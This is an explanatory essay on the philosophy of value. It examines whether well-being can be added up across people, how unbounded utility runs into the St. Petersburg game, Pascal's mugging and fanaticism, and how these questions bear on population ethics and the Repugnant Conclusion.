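A population's goodness satisfies the axioms only if it is the sum of what its members' lives contribute. This is *totalism*, the view that the better of two populations is always the one with more total well-being. Egalitarians reject it because they reject independence. A village where everyone is at level 8 seems better than an equally large village where everyone is at level 7. But if we join each village to a town of a thousand people at level 7, a strict egalitarian may prefer the combination with the level-7 village, because everyone would then be equally well off. Many egalitarians say they care about both total well-being and equality, so they need a way to define the total without assuming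 that nothing else matters.

If we instead compare populations directly by how much well-being they contain, we assume that populations contain amounts of it. Someone who doubts that well-being has a sum will doubt this too. Similarly, an anvil is denser than a feather, but it makes no sense to ask how many feathers contain as much density as the anvil.

A third possibility is to compare how good the lives are *for the people who live them*. Suppose one population has ten people at level 8 and another has a thousand at level 1. It is natural to say that the first population is better for its members than the second is for its own, and adding more people at level 1 to the second would not change this. If we summed well-being instead, the second population would already be ahead, by 1,000 to 80.

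Nebel traces all these difficulties to the fact that well-being is how good things are *for a person*. A population isn't a person, so when we join lives in this way, the goodness of the result is no longer goodness for anyone.

### One life after another

The philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested comparing groups of people by asking which group's lives you would prefer to live, one after another. You might live Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's, without remembering the first during the second. The total well-being in a world is then the value, for one person, of living every life in it. On this view, the total is still good for someone, and a life can still be worth more than the sum of the values of its parts.

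However, it may be impossible for one person to live two lives. If you survive only as long as someone's memories and intentions are continuous with yours, you could not wake up as Napoleon with no trace of your earlier life. And if you are essentially a human organism, you may be able to live only once. A defender can reply that we need only imagine living the lives in sequence, but if that is impossible, there may be no fact about how good it would be.

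This proposal also implies that if your life is good, it would be better for you to live it twice, and better still to live it a thousand times. But someone can reasonably think that her life is good and not want to live it again. She might at least prefer a series of varied lives to the same number of repetitions, but independence rules out this preference if the varied lives are only as good as hers.

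The order of the lives may matter too. It seems especially tragic to work all your life for justice and then be reborn as the person who destroys what you achieved. It seems less bad to cause great injustice first and spend the next life repairing it, even if the individual lives are just as good as in the first case.

This proposal and the two before it also assume that a life has the same value whatever other lives there are. But perhaps a person's life goes worse if her descendants slander her after her death, or better if later generations complete a project she helped with. If having a loving spouse is good for a person, the value of her life depends partly on someone else's life.

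### Joining facts about what is good for someone

Nebel's last proposal joins propositions. It is good for Ann that she is happy now. It is also good for her that she is happy now and there are at least seven giraffes, but only because she is happy now. Nebel calls a proposition *welfare-basic* for a person if it is good or bad for her in the most fundamental way, without getting its value from another proposition as the one about giraffes does.

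Joining two propositions with "and" doesn't always add their values. "Ann is happy and Ann is happy" is no better for her than "Ann is happy". Some welfare-basic propositions contradict each other, so they can't both be true. Some combinations are what G. E. Moore called *organic unities*, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. For instance, enjoying an excellent piece of work may be worth more than the enjoyment and the work would be separately.

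Moore kept a kind of addition by counting the combination as an extra item with its own value. Suppose the enjoyment is worth 2 and the work is worth 3, but the two together are worth 9. The remaining 4 is the value of enjoying *that work*. Nebel, following the philosopher Sven Danielsson, treats the enjoyment of that work as a third welfare-basic proposition, so that 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

This keeps value additive, perhaps too easily. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) argues that whether value is additive matters only where, roughly, both wholes and parts can exist independently. Enjoyment of the work fails this condition because it cannot exist without the work. If we may add such a part whenever a sum comes out wrong, the claim that value is additive rules out very little.

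To join the propositions properly, Nebel replaces them with substitutes that are just as good but do not interact. In the example, the substitutes would be three propositions worth 2, 3 and 4 whose combination does not imply any further good or bad. The same method works for two people. We look for one person and a set of propositions that do not interact, some as good for her as Ann's are for Ann and the others as good for her as Bob's are for Bob. The sum of Ann's and Bob's well-being is how good it would be for this person if all the substitutes were true.

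Independence is now plausible, because the substitutes leave nothing out. The method doesn't require well-being to add up over time, and it allows other people's lives to affect how good a life is. But it needs a great many substitutes. Finding the total well-being of a city requires a possible person for whom substitutes for every citizen's goods could all be true at once without interacting. If the best things in life depend on how a life's parts fit together, such as recovering from a failure or keeping a marriage going through an illness, they may have no substitutes of this kind.

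The method also needs welfare-basic propositions to have the right amount of detail. If each one describes a whole possible world, no two can be true together, so we cannot join any. If they are very general, infinitely many may be true of one person.

### Accepting the costs

Nebel concludes that philosophers cannot take sums of well-being for granted. Nebel says it would be premature to conclude that there is no such thing as the sum of well-being, but does not know whether there is one or whether ethics needs one. There may also be other ways of joining well-being, though Nebel expects them to involve controversial commitments too. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value*, the abstract of an Oxford talk, goes further and rejects extensive measurement as an implausible model for value.

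A utilitarian can reply by accepting the commitments. Someone who is already a hedonist and a totalist, and who thinks a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's, can say that well-being adds up in the first or second way without giving up any of her views. Her position is then consistent, but this gives other people no reason to accept it.

She would have a stronger case if she could persuade them that well-being adds up, because Nebel proves that most of classical utilitarianism then follows from modest assumptions. Suppose well-being satisfies the five axioms, and for any number of lives there could be a single life as good as all of them joined. Maximising total well-being is then the only way of ranking outcomes that meets these conditions:

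- If the same people exist in two outcomes and one is better for all of them, it is better overall.
- Within a fixed group, it doesn't matter who has which life.
- How two outcomes compare depends only on how well off people are in them.
- The goodness of outcomes also satisfies the five axioms.

Harsanyi's theorem also imposes the same axioms on individuals and on society, but its axioms are about risk. For a fixed group, it does not distinguish maximising the total from maximising the average, whereas Nebel's theorem singles out the total. However, Nebel's result depends heavily on the last condition, which the egalitarian who preferred the second village rejects.

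### Gains and losses without a total

A utilitarian can also do without a total. We can join the two hours from noon to two to the three hours from two to five and get five hours, even though we can't add two o'clock to five o'clock. Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* treats well-being the same way. *Interval Utilitarianism* joins people's gains and losses, not their levels of well-being. If a policy makes Ann 5 units better off and Bob and Cat each 2 units worse off, the result is a gain of 1 unit, so the policy is an improvement. This is true whether the three of them are flourishing or miserable, so we don't need a zero point for well-being.

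Comparing outcomes by people's gains and losses doesn't work when the outcomes contain different people, since someone who exists in only one of them neither gains nor loses. The obvious extension is to maximise average well-being, but this has an unacceptable consequence. If everyone's life is horrible, adding people whose lives are very slightly less horrible counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

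Sen developed the usual framework for ranking outcomes by people's well-being. A rule in this framework ranks outcomes using a number for each person's well-being in each outcome. These numbers partly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale, so theorists require the ranking to stay the same when we change the unit or the zero in any way that the scale allows. If well-being has only an interval scale, this requirement and some modest assumptions imply that adding a person improves the world if and only if her life is better than average.

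Nebel avoids this requirement by taking degrees of well-being as basic. A rule's results may then change when everyone's level really rises, and the rule can treat a particular level as special. Similarly, a rock collector can keep only minerals above a certain hardness, even though the Mohs scale of hardness is only ordinal.

This gives the utilitarian a way to compare populations of different sizes. She can choose a level, measure how far above or below it each person is, and add the distances. If everyone is 100 units below the level, adding someone 99 units below it now makes things worse. She can also give extra weight to distances below the level. Her ranking behaves like a ranking by totals, but she is adding distances from a chosen level, which are like Celsius readings, and she doesn't have to claim that this level is zero well-being.

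The same idea offers a way round Arrow's most famous result. He proved that if all we know is how each person ranks the outcomes, no rule can rank them for society and meet a few conditions that seem reasonable, including that nobody is a dictator. Nebel describes a rule that sets a special level of well-being for each person and ranks an outcome higher if more people are above their levels in it. If the numbers are equal, the rule follows one person's interests. The rule isn't attractive, but it makes nobody a dictator and doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's.

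Nebel points out that even classical utilitarianism, which needs a way of joining levels of well-being, doesn't need addition. Suppose we label rods of one, two and three metres with the numbers 2, 4 and 8. Joining the first two rods end to end gives one as long as the third, and multiplying their labels gives the third rod's label, since 2 × 4 = 8. These labels represent the lengths as well as the usual ones do. A classical utilitarian can likewise write the joining of levels of well-being as a sum or a product.

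We can ask what makes a special level special. Nebel allows that the answer may be a brute fact about which outcomes are better. A critic may object that if everyone were better off by the same amount, nobody could tell, so we could never know whether people were above or below the level. Nebel replies that we may not be able to know the correct ranking fully, and that we can sometimes judge that one outcome is better before we know how well off anyone is. Rules without special levels are simpler, which Nebel considers a point in their favour but not a decisive one.

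### Knutsson's doubts about amounts of happiness

Distances between levels of well-being are still quantities, and Knutsson (2016) does not believe that happiness, suffering or well-being come in quantities with enough structure to be added.

The essay concentrates on claims about net balances, such as that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. Suppose Ann is suffering, Ben, Chloe and Diana are happy, and Ann's suffering is twice as great as each of the others' happiness. The balance is then positive, since −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. This calculation requires a single ratio scale that measures both happiness and suffering for everyone. Knutsson doubts that happiness and suffering are alike enough for that. It hardly makes sense to say that someone has close relationships five times as much as other people deceive her. Comparing happiness with suffering may be similar, even if we can compare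 one pain with another.

Suppose someone else puts Ann's suffering at −4, so that the balance is −1. Knutsson thinks such disagreements are usually not about facts, because a judgement about how *great* someone's suffering is, compared with other people's happiness, partly expresses how *bad* the speaker thinks it is. This makes it hard to state the utilitarian view that suffering and happiness have equal weight, or the view of some opponents that suffering has more. If we cannot measure the amounts before we evaluate them, −4 could mean four units of suffering at the ordinary weight or two units at double weight.

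Ng's method of counting noticeable steps would supply such amounts. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö refines it to include differences that people notice only indirectly. In Ng's coffee example, he would count 1.95 spoons of sugar as slightly worse than 2, although the drinker cannot tell them apart directly. Knutsson praises the clarity of this proposal but doubts that it measures anything that matters. A mind engineered to notice minute changes in how it felt would pass through far more steps than a human does, but Knutsson would be reluctant to say that it suffered far more. A person who reports a step by saying that she now feels worse may also be evaluating her new state, not just describing it.

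A brain scanner would not settle the matter either, because someone would first have to decide which brain processes count as suffering twice as great as another person's happiness.

Knutsson does not claim to have proved that measurement is impossible, and some of these doubts apply less to Nebel's project. Nebel asks about well-being, which already concerns how good things are for people, so the fact that judgements about it are evaluative is no objection. Nebel's project depends on whether facts about what is good for people have the structure that the axioms describe. Knutsson doubts this too, but in the essay argues mainly against value-free measurement.

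Knutsson suggests two ways to compare outcomes if there are no amounts of well-being to add. One is to learn as much as possible about each outcome and then judge it as a whole. The other, which the writer Brian Tomasik uses, is to make up numbers that express one's own values and then do the arithmetic. Neither method can be closer to the true total, because there would be no true total. But made-up numbers let other people see how someone reached a conclusion, and the result can surprise the person who made them up. If it conflicts with her judgement of the whole, she has to decide which to change.

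## The St. Petersburg game: expected value with no upper limit

Someone who represents her values by numbers, whether measured or made up, has to decide whether the numbers can rise without limit. This matters most when she takes risks. The classic illustration is a gambling puzzle that Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, attributes to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

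In the St. Petersburg game, a dealer tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* presents the puzzle as how much a person should pay to play.

### What the game is worth

The usual advice is to multiply each prize by its probability and add up the results.

| First heads on toss | Chance | Prize | Chance × prize |
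|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |

Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payout, and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected payout is infinite. A person who maximises expected money should therefore give everything she owns to play, although she has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that an extra dollar is worth less to someone the more money they already have, and proposed that the utility of money grows like a logarithm. If we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the player's existing wealth, a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has a utility of *n*. The expected utility of the game is then 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 and so on, which adds up to 2. Since $4 also has a utility of 2, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $4.

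Another answer is that no bank can pay the largest prizes. Suppose the bank holds 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and pays all of it if the coin lands tails forty times in a row. Each of the first forty tosses adds a dollar to the game's expected value. Forty tails in a row has a chance of one in 2⁴⁰ and adds one more dollar, so the game is worth $41 to someone who cares only about expected money. Doubling the bank's money would add only another dollar.

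### Menger's larger prizes

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that Bernoulli's answer works only for the original prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that pays $10² for heads on the first toss, $10⁴ on the second, $10⁸ on the third and $10¹⁶ on the fourth. With logarithms to base 10, the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each toss again adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

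The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for each toss *n* the dealer can offer some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If utility has an upper limit, no such prize exists once 2ⁿ exceeds that limit, however much money the bank has.

For example, suppose a person values *x* dollars at 1 − 1/(1 + *x*), the bounded function from the first table. Bernoulli's game then has an expected utility of about 0.764, so it is worth about $3.25 to her. The version with the huge prizes is worth about $200. No choice of prizes can raise the expected utility above 1.

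### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow utility to have no upper limit if they apply only to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. For example, a person who values every additional dollar equally can satisfy all of them. But she cannot satisfy them all if they are extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg game.

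One such condition is continuity. If she prefers the game to $2, and $2 to nothing, continuity requires that she prefer the $2 to some sufficiently small chance of playing. But a version of the game that pays nothing if it runs past three million tosses has an expected payout of $3 million, so even a one-in-a-million chance of playing it is worth $3, which is more than the $2. The same chance of playing the full game is better still. Allowing more tosses gives the same result for any chance, however small. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this point back at least to Kenneth Arrow.

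The statistician Leonard Savage used a different condition, which requires a gamble's value to lie between the values of its possible outcomes. The St. Petersburg game violates this condition too, because it is worth more than any finite sum but always pays a finite sum. Goodsell observes that the player is therefore certain to be disappointed.

We can also extend the theory without requiring a ceiling on utility. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) uses a condition called truncation-continuity to allow unbounded utility together with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes but finite expected values, such as normal distributions. So a ceiling follows only if we want the theory to cover gambles like Menger's as well and to keep one of the stronger conditions.

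### Lin and the two tickets

Russell and Isaacs's *Infinite Prospects* (2020) defends one of the stronger conditions with a story about Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to another such game, played with a different coin, and to add $100. The ride costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's game has just finished and paid $16. Swapping would now give her $116, but her own unplayed game is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps her ticket and goes home $50 poorer.

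Lin would have done the same if the stranger's ticket had paid a billion dollars. She could have known from the start that she would refuse the swap, whatever she learned.

Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Suppose a question has a list of possible answers, each with some chance of being true. Under the principle, if a person would prefer one option to another whichever answer she learned, she should prefer it before she learns the answer. Lin would prefer her own ticket after learning any result of the stranger's game, so she should prefer it now. She would also prefer the stranger's ticket after learning any result of her own game, so she should prefer that ticket now too, but she can't prefer each ticket to the other.

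Savage accepted this principle for questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the reasons for the finite version support the infinite one equally well. In both cases, people who violate the principle can choose a course of action that is sure to leave them worse off than an available alternative, and will sometimes pay to avoid information. Someone who accepts these consequences in Lin's case has less reason to object to them in ordinary gambles.

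Their principle rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, but it does not quite require bounded utility. Suppose Maggie thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, so she prefers any chance of the aquarium to a certainty of the park. No single real-valued utility function represents her preferences, but she can still satisfy the principle. Someone who ranks Haydn's life lexically above the oyster's can satisfy it too, if the value of each kind of life has a ceiling.

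Russell and Isaacs have doubts about this conclusion. They discuss a Methuselah who says that, however small the chance of gaining extra years of life, he would take it over a guaranteed dollar if the number of years were large enough. His preferences seem reasonable but violate the principle, and Russell and Isaacs write that they are "not sure what to think."

### An improvement that changes nothing

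In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano derives a contradiction using an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. He does not need a utility function, and he does not assume that a person can compare every pair of gambles, or even that her preferences are transitive. Suppose the prizes are 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and a gamble offers them with the chances below.

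| Chance | Prize | Replace it with a coin toss between 0 and |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | 27 |

Each replacement is an improvement. For instance, a coin toss between 0 and 3 is worth 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. So it seems that making all the replacements must improve the gamble. But the chance of winning 1 is now half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, both as before. The chance of winning nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to 1/2. The new gamble is the same as the original, so if the replacements improved it, it would be better than itself.

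The result is worse if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each of the first four prizes by its chance gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125 and −1.6875.

- If we group the first with the second and the third with the fourth, every group is worse than nothing.
- If we leave the first alone and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, every group is better than nothing.

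The same gamble is therefore a mixture of bad gambles and also a mixture of good ones.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utility. But a person who really cares this much about extreme outcomes cannot drop her preferences just because they cause trouble. He suggests she may have to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, which he admits is drastic.

Several readers of Christiano's post preferred to exclude the troublesome gambles by requiring extreme outcomes to be so improbable that expected utility is finite. Christiano replied that his own beliefs don't meet this condition. His expectation of how many happy people there might be seems to diverge, as the expected payoff does in the St. Petersburg game.

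### Goodsell's defence of unbounded utility

Goodsell accepts the strange consequences because he thinks a ceiling leads to worse ones. Suppose the total value of happy lives has a ceiling, and a trillion happy lives come very close to it. A fair coin will decide which of two worlds exists, and you choose between two policies.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar | 100 trillion births, of whom one trillion live happily and the rest die painlessly as babies |
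| No chocolate | The same person without the bar | All 100 trillion live happily |

If the value of a trillion happy lives is close enough to the upper limit on value, saving another 99 trillion people adds less value than the chocolate bar. By expected utility, the policy with chocolate is then better. Goodsell calls this judgement ridiculous.

He therefore has to say which of the conflicting principles is false. To isolate it, he compares two St. Petersburg games that use the same series of tosses. One counts from the first toss, while the other ignores that toss and counts from the second. Both games offer the same prizes with the same chances, so they seem equally good.

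Now suppose you learn that, after the first toss, heads took another *n* tosses to appear. The second game pays 2ⁿ. The first game pays 2 if the first toss was heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was tails, which averages 2ⁿ + 1. So the first game pays 1 more on average whatever *n* is, and the Countable Sure Thing Principle implies that it is better even before you learn *n*.

Goodsell keeps the judgement that the games are equally good and rejects the principle for questions with infinitely many answers. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane take the opposite side in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They extend a standard of coherence to unbounded gambles and show that it forbids indifference between some gambles with the same chances of the same prizes.

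Goodsell proves that his remaining principles are consistent with unbounded utility. They include the sure-thing principle for finitely many answers, the comparability of all gambles, and the rule that a gamble is better if it gives a better chance of good outcomes at every level. His theory avoids Christiano's contradiction because it does not imply that infinitely many improvements add up to an improvement, but Lin still makes her pointless trip under it.

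Goodsell also rejects a common way of avoiding the problem, Richard Jeffrey's argument that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell answers that the expected value can be infinite even if the dealer might be unable to pay. Suppose the chance that she can pay the prize for toss *n* is 1/*n*. The tosses then contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. If the chance were 1/*n*², the sum would stay below 1.65. Whether real choices avoid infinite expectations therefore depends on how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes get larger, and Jeffrey gives no reason to think they fall quickly enough.

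### The devil's 50,000 trades

The problems so far involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but Beckstead and Thomas construct one in which every gamble has only two. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

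| Trades | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 0.5 | about 5 × 10⁶⁹² |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Each trade looks excellent, but anyone who makes all of them gives up a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive features.

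- A *reckless* theory says that for any good outcome and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize at that probability is better than the good outcome for certain.
- A *timid* theory says that in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory says that each ticket is better than the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

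Someone who values *x* years of life at *x*/(1 + *x*), the same bounded function as before, is timid. Her first ticket has an expected value of 0.5, and the next three have expected values of about 0.908, 0.988 and 0.996007. The fourth trade would lower the expected value to about 0.995906, so she refuses it. She would refuse even if the devil offered 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, because even a life at the ceiling would give the new ticket an expected value of only about 0.996006, slightly less than that of the ticket she already holds.

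A timid theory has stranger implications in other cases. Suppose a coin toss decides how your life goes. If you choose A, heads brings ten billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. If you choose B, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings two hours of misery. If your value function is nearly flat after ten billion years, the extra hour of misery outweighs all the extra happiness, so you choose A.

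Timidity also conflicts with a series of apparent improvements. Suppose you have a 10 per cent chance of winning a raffle, and if you win, a machine saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 people, with a 1 per cent chance of a fault in which it saves only 999. She then offers 100,000 people, or 998 if there is a fault, and so on, with the chance of a fault staying at 1 per cent. Each change seems clearly worthwhile. After a thousand of them, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if there is a fault. The chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. On a sufficiently timid theory, the final machine is no better than the original, so the theory has to deny that at least one of the changes is an improvement.

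A limit on how bad things can be seems even harder to defend than a limit on how good they can be. If ten billion people suffering for a year were already close to the limit, raising the number of sufferers to 10⁸⁰ would add so little badness that a small pleasure for one other person could outweigh it.

Reckless theories have their own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show, without assuming expected utility theory, that these theories allow a general version of the St. Petersburg game, a gamble that is better than each of its possible outcomes. If a tiny chance of a long finite life is better than a century for certain, the same chance of an endless life must be at least as good. So reckless theories also imply that any chance of an endless life is better than any finite life for certain. A civilisation that followed such a theory might spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value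 instead of building a finite utopia, even if it was almost sure that infinite value was impossible.

Being unsure which moral theory is right does not protect a person from recklessness. Suppose she gives some weight to several theories, each of which ranks gambles by expected utility. If her own preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility and respect any agreement among the theories, then by Harsanyi's theorem her utility is a weighted sum of theirs. A sum with one unbounded term is ordinarily unbounded, so even a slight suspicion that a reckless theory is true makes her reckless. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a possible reason not to handle moral uncertainty by expected utility. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) examines several other ways to avoid the problem, including bounded value functions.

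They discuss the non-transitive option only briefly, but they think the problems with the other two make it somewhat more credible.

### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) presents recklessness as a practical problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with something much better. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger claims to have magical powers and keeps raising the reward.

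Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, and the mugger promises him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. The promise is worth a thousand expected days, so Pascal should hand over his wallet. A lower probability would not protect him if it stayed fixed as the promise grew, because the mugger could name a bigger number.

A ceiling on value protects Pascal. If no reward could be worth more than a million times as much as the wallet, he should refuse whenever the chance of getting the reward is below one in a million. Pascal might also say that bigger promises are less likely to be true. If multiplying the promised days by ten always cuts his estimate of the chance that the promise is true to a tenth or less, the bigger promise is worth no more to him than the smaller one. This is the same hope Jeffrey had, and it depends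 on what Pascal has reason to believe.

Or he could ignore every chance below one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas point out that we can describe almost any outcome in enough detail to make it that unlikely. A guaranteed year of life, for instance, could go in a trillion slightly different ways, and a person who ignored each of them would ignore the whole year. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. But the repaired rule implies that a chance of improving 10⁸⁰ lives can be no better than a chance of improving one life, if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

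In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argues that we should take seriously the possibility that it is right to accept long shots, meaning gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous gain. One of his arguments uses a series of trades like the devil's. Another is that people who refuse long shots must either treat gambles with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. A third is that, for someone who refuses long shots, the right choice may depend on how unsure she is about distant events, such as what happened in ancient India, even though she cannot affect them and would make the same choice whatever she found out.

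This last argument can also be made against having no ceiling. Lin's choice also depends on what she knows about a game she cannot affect, and her trouble arises because she has no ceiling. A defender of tiny probabilities who objects that a ceiling makes ignorance and knowledge lead to different choices must first explain why this is acceptable for Lin.

The feeling that Pascal should keep his wallet may also be unreliable. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. If we can't respond sensibly to a tenfold difference in birds, our reaction to a quadrillion days is weak evidence, but so is our reaction to Goodsell's 99 trillion babies.

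### Wine that keeps improving

Value with no upper limit also causes problems when there is no risk. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that gets better for ever, owned by someone who will never die. Whenever she thinks of opening it, she would do better to wait another day. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine, which is the worst result.

The graduate choosing between law and music had no optimal option, but she could still reject every offer that was worse than another and choose from the rest. The owner of the wine would have to reject every day under that rule, because each day is worse than some other day. Russell and Isaacs allow for such cases by criticising people for choosing something worse than an alternative only when nothing is better than that alternative. Here, every alternative has something better.

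An upper limit on the wine's value caps how much the owner can lose by opening it instead of waiting, though there is still no best day to open it. Suppose the wine's value after *t* days is 1 − 1/(1 + *t*). If she opens it on day 99, its value is 0.99, and waiting longer could not have added more than 0.01. If its value is instead *t*, which has no upper limit, waiting twice as long would always have doubled it.

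She might instead look for a day that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, and the philosopher Michael Slote defended a version of it in ethics. The owner could decide that a value of 100 is enough and drink the wine when it reaches that value, whereas she would never drink it if she insisted on the best day.

The main objection to satisficing is that it permits people to choose a worse result for no reason. Suppose one button saves eight people and another saves ten, both are equally easy to press, and eight counts as good enough. A satisficer may press the first button and let two people die. Ben Bradley has argued against satisficing in ethics on these grounds. Simon's original idea avoids the objection because it was meant for people who need time and effort to find a better option. Someone who stops searching when a better option would probably not be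 worth the extra time and effort is still maximising.

The owner of the wine has a better excuse than the person with the buttons, since whatever she does, she will pass up something better. She could therefore satisfice only when there is no best option. But she still has to choose a standard, and satisficing gives her no reason to choose 100 when a standard of 200 would give her better wine.

### A limit on goodness or caution about risk

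"Bounded utility" can mean that goodness itself has a ceiling, so that a vast number of happy lives is hardly better than a large one. It can also mean that goodness has no ceiling but the utilities we use to judge gambles do. Beckstead and Thomas describe this second view as extreme risk aversion about goodness itself.

Suppose two doctors both refuse to give up saving a million lives for certain in exchange for a 99 per cent chance of saving a trillion. The first thinks that saving a trillion people would be scarcely better than saving a million. The second thinks it would be a million times better, but won't accept even a 1 per cent risk of saving nobody. Only the first has to say that additional lives add less value, so only she is committed to a limit on how much good there can be. The second may still refuse the gamble as too risky even if its terms were much more favourable.

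Caution does not always produce a ceiling. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, cautious people give less weight to small chances of good outcomes. Someone might, for instance, square the probability, so that one chance in a million counts as one in a trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of two trillion units is then still better than one unit for certain. This person is more cautious than someone who maximises expected value, but Beckstead and Thomas show that she is also reckless unless her utilities have a ceiling.

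The distinction also requires facts about how much better one outcome is than another, independent of which gambles are worth taking. Broome doubts that we have a clear idea of such facts. If he is right, the doctors disagree only about which gambles are worth taking, and there is no limit on value separate from the limit on utility.

Those who do accept such facts face a problem if they combine unlimited goodness with limited utility. The abstract of a talk at the Australian National University describes a proof that this combination violates the *ex ante* Pareto principle that Harsanyi used. Suppose 1,000 people can each have 1 unit of well-being for certain, or a single draw can give all of them 3 units with a probability of 90 per cent and nothing otherwise. Each person judges gambles by applying the function *x*/(1 + *x*) to her own well-being, and an observer applies the same function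 to the total.

| | 1 unit each for certain | 90% chance of 3 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility for each person | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| Expected utility for the observer | 0.999 | 0.900 |

Everyone prefers the draw, but the observer chooses the certain unit. If goodness is simply the total, she can't justify this by the chance that the draw leaves all 1,000 people with nothing at once. That loss is exactly a thousand times as bad as one person's, and each person has already decided that the risk is worth taking.

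## A civilisation across billions of galaxies: bounded and unbounded value of the future

The 1,000 people in that example exist whichever option the observer chooses. When a choice also affects how many people will ever live, value with no ceiling leads, even without risk, to what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, states it as the claim that for any population of people with very high well-being, there is a better population in which everyone's well-being is positive but very low.

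Suppose ten billion people live at well-being level 100, and a life at level 1 is barely worth living. If we add up well-being, the ten billion people have a total of 1,000 billion, so 1,001 billion people at level 1 would be better. If we raise the first group to level 1,000, the second group would again be better if it were ten times larger than before.

Huemer accepts this conclusion, but many philosophers look for a way to avoid it. Even if each additional life adds less value than the last, the total can still grow past any fixed amount. To avoid the conclusion, we have to put a ceiling on the total value of such lives or deny that they add anything.

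On *critical-level* views, the value of a life is how far it is above or below some positive level, such as 5. A life at level 1 then counts as −4, so no number of these lives is better than the ten billion good ones. But 1,000 lives at level 1 count as −4,000, while ten lives of torment at level −100 count as only −1,050. These views therefore imply that, if we had to add one group or the other, it would be better to add the tormented people.

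### Extra lives that add less and less

*Value and population size* (Hurka, 1983) proposed principles on which adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. Ng later discussed a version of this view under the name Theory X′. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) formulates it as the view that a population's value is its average well-being multiplied by a number that rises with the population's size but never passes a limit.

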